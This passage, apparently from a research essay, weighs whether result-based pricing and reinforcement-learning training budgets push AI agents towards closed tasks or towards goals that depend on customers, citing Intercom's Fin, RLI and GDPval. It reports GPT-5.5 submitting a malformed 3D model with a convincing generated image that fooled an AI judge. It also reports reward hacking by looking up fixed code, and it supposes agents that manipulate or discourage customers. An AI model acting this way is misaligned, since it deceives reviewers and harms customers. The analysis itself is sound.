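Rewards in reinforcement learning act like pay, so the problem of unmeasured work can return. Extra copies of a coding agent could write documentation, but if training rewards only passing tests, none of them will have learned to write it well. This fits METR's finding that an agent's code often passed the tests but was never ready to merge, partly because documentation was missing.

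### Branwen's case for systems that act

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will favour AI systems that act over those that only advise people. An adviser has to wait for someone to carry out its advice. If a person accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system's decisions, the system can at most double its speed while that person stays involved. People also usually want a result, such as arriving somewhere, rather than good directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that current AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

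Branwen adds that acting makes systems more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became far stronger by playing against itself. An agent can also do anything an adviser can, by taking no action when acting wouldn't help.

This is a good argument for systems that act, but many of the actions Branwen describes have little to do with the outside world, such as choosing which photographs to study or deciding how long to spend on a calculation. AlphaGo's practice games made it stronger without making its success depend on anyone else. The argument about speed is also weaker when most of the delay comes from customers. If a campaign waits six weeks for customers to respond and one day for a manager's approval, removing the manager saves only about 2% of the time.

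### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to provide many services under human direction. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time. Together, such services could do nearly everything a single general agent could, including developing new services. Drexler argues that general agents therefore add no compelling value, that real projects tend to divide into smaller tasks, and that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

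The difficulty with Drexler's view is that somebody has to divide the project and fit the pieces together. When services were slow or narrow, that took a small part of the total effort. As they become fast and general, it can become the largest part, and a single model with all the necessary skills could do this work too. The view is most convincing for projects with clear boundaries between the parts, such as a bridge design that separate teams can test, and less so for a new business whose owner doesn't yet know what the parts are. Drexler also recognises that services could make dangerous general agents easier to build.

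### Short-term goals and the AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) predict that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. By this they mean producing things that people can evaluate on their own merits, such as software, a bridge design or a scientific paper. By contrast, nobody can assess a company's strategy with confidence before trying it. They expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

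One reason is that extra intelligence may help less as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but neither is much use for predicting a particular day next year. Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army test scores, in which the chief executives of large companies averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, lower than doctors at about 1.2. Their view also fits the result from the simulated start-up, where a program with fixed rules earned more than the best AI agents.

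Long tasks are also hard to learn from. If every step has a 1% chance of ruining an attempt, about 37% of 100-step attempts succeed, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts do. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. They argue that an AI programmer rewarded separately for each task would have no reason to write a faulty test now in order to score better later.

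However, a company might choose an AI chief executive that was only as good as its present manager but much cheaper. The Swedish scores show whom companies appoint, not how much they would gain from better planning. A reader of the essay objected that engineers and scientists need long-term plans too, for example when they choose the structure of a large program.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right, a short-term goal isn't necessarily a closed task. One of their examples is choosing shares today to get the highest return next week, and that return depends on what other traders do.

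### The seller's goal and the model's goal

Even if competition leads more companies to sell results, their AI agents might still have narrow goals. Similarly, a person who washes dishes at a restaurant only has to get them clean, even though the restaurant's income depends on critics, rivals and the weather.

A buyer's wider goal can reach a model through its instructions, as when Andon Labs tells agents that it will judge them by their bank balance. It can also reach the model through training, if a developer rewards it for results and it learns to pursue them without any instruction. The contract between the buyer and the seller does neither by itself:

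| | AI agent has a narrow task | AI agent has learned or received the wider goal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays for 20 adverts | The agent writes them to a brief | Training on past sales has taught the agent to write whatever makes people buy |
| Buyer pays for each extra sale | A manager gives agents separate pieces of the campaign | The agency tells one agent to sell as many tents as possible |

Prices and contracts alone therefore can't show what goals the agents have. Someone who buys 20 adverts for a fixed price might get them from a model that learned to manipulate customers. A company that pays for each extra sale might be paying for work by agents that never had any reason to influence a customer.

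### A tent campaign in five closed tasks

Suppose the tent company offers an agency £20 for every tent it sells above last summer's total. A human manager at the agency divides the campaign into five tasks for AI agents:

| Task | Check |
|---|---|
| List the ten most common complaints in 3,000 customer reviews | A hand count of the reviews gives the same list |
| Write 20 adverts of up to 90 characters | A program counts the characters and compares each claim with the tent's specifications |
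| Build an ordering page | It loads within two seconds and test orders go through |
| Divide £50,000 between five websites | The division does well on last year's recorded sales |
| Find out which adverts sold most in the first fortnight | A separate calculation from the sales records gives the same answer |

The manager chooses the adverts, buys the space and decides what to change after a fortnight. The agency's income depends on customers, rival tent makers and the websites, but none of them can affect an agent's score. As long as the checks are sound, an agent gains nothing by misleading a customer. The manager might gain from misleading customers and could order adverts that do so, but the manager is a person whom the company can question and a court can punish.

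Splitting the work this way can make the company miss a better way to sell tents. The reviews might show that the tent's zip keeps breaking, in which case a better zip could sell more tents than any advert. The agent would list the complaint, but nobody has asked it what the company should do, so the manager has to notice that a better zip could raise sales. The manager is more likely to miss this in an unfamiliar market, which is where letting a well-informed worker choose is most valuable in Prendergast's model.

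The pieces may also fit together badly. The adverts could promise an easy family holiday while the ordering page shows climbers on a glacier, and both would pass their checks. The advertising budget could be based on the websites customers used last year, when they have since moved to others. This is the problem Baker describes, with five measures that each differ a little from what the company wants.

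The manager also limits how fast the work gets done. If the agents take 20 minutes to make a round of changes and the manager takes five hours to review it, agents that worked instantly would shorten the round by only 6%. A single agent in charge of the whole campaign could revise the adverts every hour.

The agency could recover some of this value by letting an agent choose among approved adverts and websites within a fixed budget. Prendergast finds that this partial freedom can be best when uncertainty is moderate, with the buyer still checking the work instead of the result. Customers would stay outside the agent's footprint if the manager scored each choice before the sales came in, as in process-based feedback. They would be part of it if the score were the number of tents sold, even though the agent could influence them only through approved adverts.

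The agency might eventually give the manager's job to an AI agent as well. The agents writing adverts and building pages could keep the same closed tasks. But if the new manager's goal were to sell more tents, its success would depend on customers and rivals, and it could use the other agents' work to influence them.

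## Evidence from prices, contracts and training budgets

Some companies already charge for AI agents' work by the result, but these results are much smaller than a summer's extra tent sales. Many are judged by whether one customer stopped asking for help.

### What counts as a resolved case

The software company Intercom charges $0.99 each time its customer-service agent, Fin, achieves an "outcome". The main kind of outcome is a resolved case. A case counts as resolved if the customer confirms the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, Intercom assumes the answer worked. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, and charges nothing if the customer never replied to a question from Fin.

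The payment therefore depends mostly on what one customer does over about a day, and even a wrong answer earns $0.99 if the customer doesn't come back to complain. If an agent's goal were to earn that payment, its footprint would include the customer and any colleague who might take over the conversation, but would leave out most of what the buyer cares about in the long run, such as whether the customer orders again.

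A conversation also counts as resolved if the customer gives up in frustration and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. An agent that had learned to maximise paid resolutions could therefore gain by discouraging customers as well as by helping them. This would harm customers but give the agent little reason to influence anyone outside the conversation.

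Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that ends by handing the case to a person. For example, a shop could have Fin collect the order number and a photo of a broken kettle. Intercom would earn its fee whether or not anyone replaced the kettle, so this is nearly a closed task.

Fin can also talk to possible buyers and check them against criteria the client company sets. Intercom charges $9.99 for each person who meets the criteria and $0.99 for each who doesn't. Intercom's O'Reilly explains in *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales* that the company charges this way instead of taking a share of revenue because Fin controls only this part of the sale.

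The flat fee and a commission could bring in the same income. If one qualified lead in 20 spends $4,000, a 5% commission would earn $200 per sale, or $10 per qualified lead. But the commission would also depend on the product, the salesperson who takes over and rival companies' offers, while the flat fee depends only on whether people meet the criteria. The flat fee pays Intercom ten times as much for accepting someone as for turning them away, so the client has a good reason to write strict criteria.

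Charging by result requires both sides to agree that the result happened. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom employee points out that clients can review what Fin resolved and judge its value themselves. Chargebee says that Intercom had tracked resolved conversations long before Fin existed, so it already had a definition of success that clients accepted.

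A vendor's article, Bear Lumen's *The $0.99 Resolution*, argues that pricing by result works only when the result is a clear yes or no. It also mentions Chargeflow, which charges 25% of the chargebacks it recovers. Chargebacks are card payments that a bank reversed after the cardholder disputed them. Banks and cardholders can affect Chargeflow's income, so that income depends on more people than income from a support chat does, but each case still concerns a single payment.

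Few AI sellers are publicly known to take a share of a client's total sales, savings or investment returns, and nobody seems to have counted them. Such deals may be more common in private contracts, since large companies often negotiate their own terms. Most of the agents known to have run a whole business with real money, such as those in Andon Labs' shops, did so as experiments. The cryptocurrency agents in Anthropic's usage records might be an exception, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone executed their trades.

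### Paid projects that end with a file

The evidence is much better for work that ends when the worker hands over a file. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 projects from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The median price was $200. The agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

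One project asks for a 60-second animated advert that builds trust in a tree-care company. The company presumably wanted more customers, but the reviewers judge only the advert, so homeowners' reactions and a rival's prices can't affect the score. A ten-minute advert would take far longer to make, but its score would still depend only on the files and the reviewers. So even a very long task can be closed if it is judged only on the files delivered, although human review is a less fixed check than a speed test.

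*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes work that ends at delivery from responsibility that continues while other people respond or new events occur. Work can end at delivery even when it involves contacting someone. AndroidWorld, a test of how well agents use a phone, counts a messaging task as complete once the message appears in the phone's database. The recipient is within the agent's actual reach, but the score doesn't depend on whether they read the message.

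The RLI leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients or long-term evaluation, such as search engine optimisation, which can take months to move a website higher in search results. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so it can't show how much freelance work depends on customers or rivals.

Scores on the RLI have risen quickly. When it came out in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. The latest figures, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

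GPT-6 Astra's score is much lower than its time horizon suggests. METR's curve predicts success on about 73% of tasks that take 11.5 hours, given a horizon of 40 hours and the slope of 0.8 from the earlier worked example. Dependence on the outside world can't explain the difference, because the RLI projects are closed too. Many of them require visual or audio skills that METR's software tasks don't, and reviewers compare the work with a professional's. In the first round of testing, the usual problems were amateurish work, missing pieces and damaged files.

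The Center for AI Safety also checked whether agents did worse on projects that took people longer, and found that their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly. Agents can fail at transcribing music, which can be quick for a professional, but finish some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. METR considers price a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, so this result fits the finding that the price of SWE-Lancer's freelance software jobs did not predict a model's success.

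These findings suggest that task length predicts difficulty only among fairly similar tasks. When METR reports that a time horizon has doubled, it doesn't follow that agents can do twice as much of the paid work people do.

Human reviewers remain important on the RLI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model alongside a convincing picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice the deception. The footprint here includes the reviewer's attention, but not the client's neighbours, builders or future buyers.

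*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of similar work in a wider range of jobs. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The researchers found that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of experts, and that scores were rising roughly in a straight line. That isn't directly comparable with exponential growth in time horizons, because a score out of 100% has a ceiling.

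OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes. But Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the model on GDPval tasks and found that it averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. One agent can evidently take far fewer steps than another on the same kind of work, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how demanding the work is.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents benchmarks. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole jobs. Epoch AI's tests on its own work are less self-contained, since agents have to gather context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models scored 65% on average.

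Buyers seem to want some longer projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. But these projects are for human freelancers, and a larger budget doesn't show whether the client will judge the file delivered or its effects.

### Why a quick check is cheap to train on

Developers also buy tasks, mainly to train models on. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in a training environment, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code. Each task in the environment comes with a grader, usually a program or another language model, that scores the attempt.

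Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

The developer pays for the grader once and can then reuse it. If a task costs $1,000 and a model attempts it 128 times, that is about $8 per attempt, plus computing costs. Andon Labs' 77-hour trial with real businesses lost $2,742 over 15 attempts, or about $183 each before computing costs. A developer could run the same coding task again next year with a better model, but repeating the business trial would mean paying for new adverts and finding new customers.

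Repetition matters because models learn by comparing attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the comparison doesn't show which approach was better. Several interviewees therefore wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. With a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 73%. A coding task can be attempted 64 times in parallel on copies of a folder, while 64 parallel attempts at running a café would take 64 cafés, each with its own staff and customers.

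Slow results add a further cost. In a 2020 report on forecasting advanced AI, Ajeya Cotra used "horizon length" to mean roughly how much experience a model has to process before its developer can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. In simplified form,

training computation = computation per second of experience × horizon length × number of samples

Other things being equal, learning from feedback that comes after an hour of experience takes 3,600 times as much computation as learning from feedback that comes after a second. Only the model's experience counts here, and it can be much shorter than the wait for feedback. An agent that waits a month for customers to respond may process almost nothing in that time, so the wait adds little to the computing bill but still delays the next round of training by a month.

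The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a broader rule in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He considers a task easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, each check is fast, many checks can run at once, and the results contain little noise and can rank solutions by quality. A quarter's profit is an agreed number that ranks one strategy above another, but it takes three months to arrive and luck affects it a lot.

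This luck can make learning very slow. Suppose a new version of an agent raises a campaign's profit by 2% on average, while luck varies profits with a standard deviation of 20%. The developer would need to run about 800 campaigns with each version for the improvement to equal two standard errors. By contrast, a program that times code could detect a 2% improvement in speed in a few minutes.

### What developers are buying

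In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Actual spending may have been much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* includes an investor's estimate that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use. Both sums are small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double the previous year's amount.

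Coding and mathematics came first, but interviewees saw fast growth in simulated office work, such as filing expenses, making pivot tables and updating customer records. Coding environments are also becoming more like real workplaces, with project trackers and code review tools. This realism makes the environments look more open than they are. An agent that corrects a customer's address in a copied sales database learns to use the software, but the customer doesn't exist and can't react to what the agent does.

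Interviewees also described growing interest in longer tasks, in which an agent works through several browser tabs and programs before submitting something. These tasks could lengthen time horizons considerably while success still depended on a grader inside the environment. Some developers also want agents to get more practice at conversations with users, which would add one real or simulated person to the footprint, as a support case does.

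The interviewees worried most about reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Builders make many rounds of changes to close such loopholes, so part of the training budget goes to keeping the footprint small.

Much less is public about learning from live results. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can use its users' data to build training tasks. No developer seems to have published what it spends on training agents to raise real sales or profits.

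### Where buyers and developers pull in different directions

At present, training seems to push AI agents towards long closed tasks more strongly than buyers push them towards goals that depend on more of the world. Developers are paying for longer tasks, and the ones they describe are scored by a grader at the end. Where buyers pay for results, the best-documented cases are short exchanges with one person. For now, the longest tasks are mostly not the ones that depend most directly on customers.

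The evidence for this comparison is thin. The interviews cover a small, secretive industry, and several interviewees sell environments. Intercom's prices show what one company offers, but not how many results of each kind its clients buy. Benchmarks can't supply the missing evidence either. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks cover only 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list of American jobs, and only 6 of 22 sales occupations. Mercor sells training data and so has an interest in pointing out gaps, but the low figure for sales is consistent with the RLI's exclusion of work with clients.

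The two pressures also conflict less than they appear to. Buyers writing contracts and developers training models both need a result they can check, preferably soon and without much argument. This favours a resolved support case over a year's growth in revenue.

Pricing by result could gradually change what developers train on, because it produces records of which conversations succeeded. The result of a support conversation is known within about a day, and a large seller could collect a great many of these results. Training on them would be fairly cheap and would reward a model directly for how customers behave. Developers might next track whether qualified leads end up buying. That could take weeks, and the result would also depend on salespeople and rival offers. So if training moves towards results in the world, it may start with tasks that take a person a few minutes, well before it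 reaches the week-long projects at the top of METR's trend.
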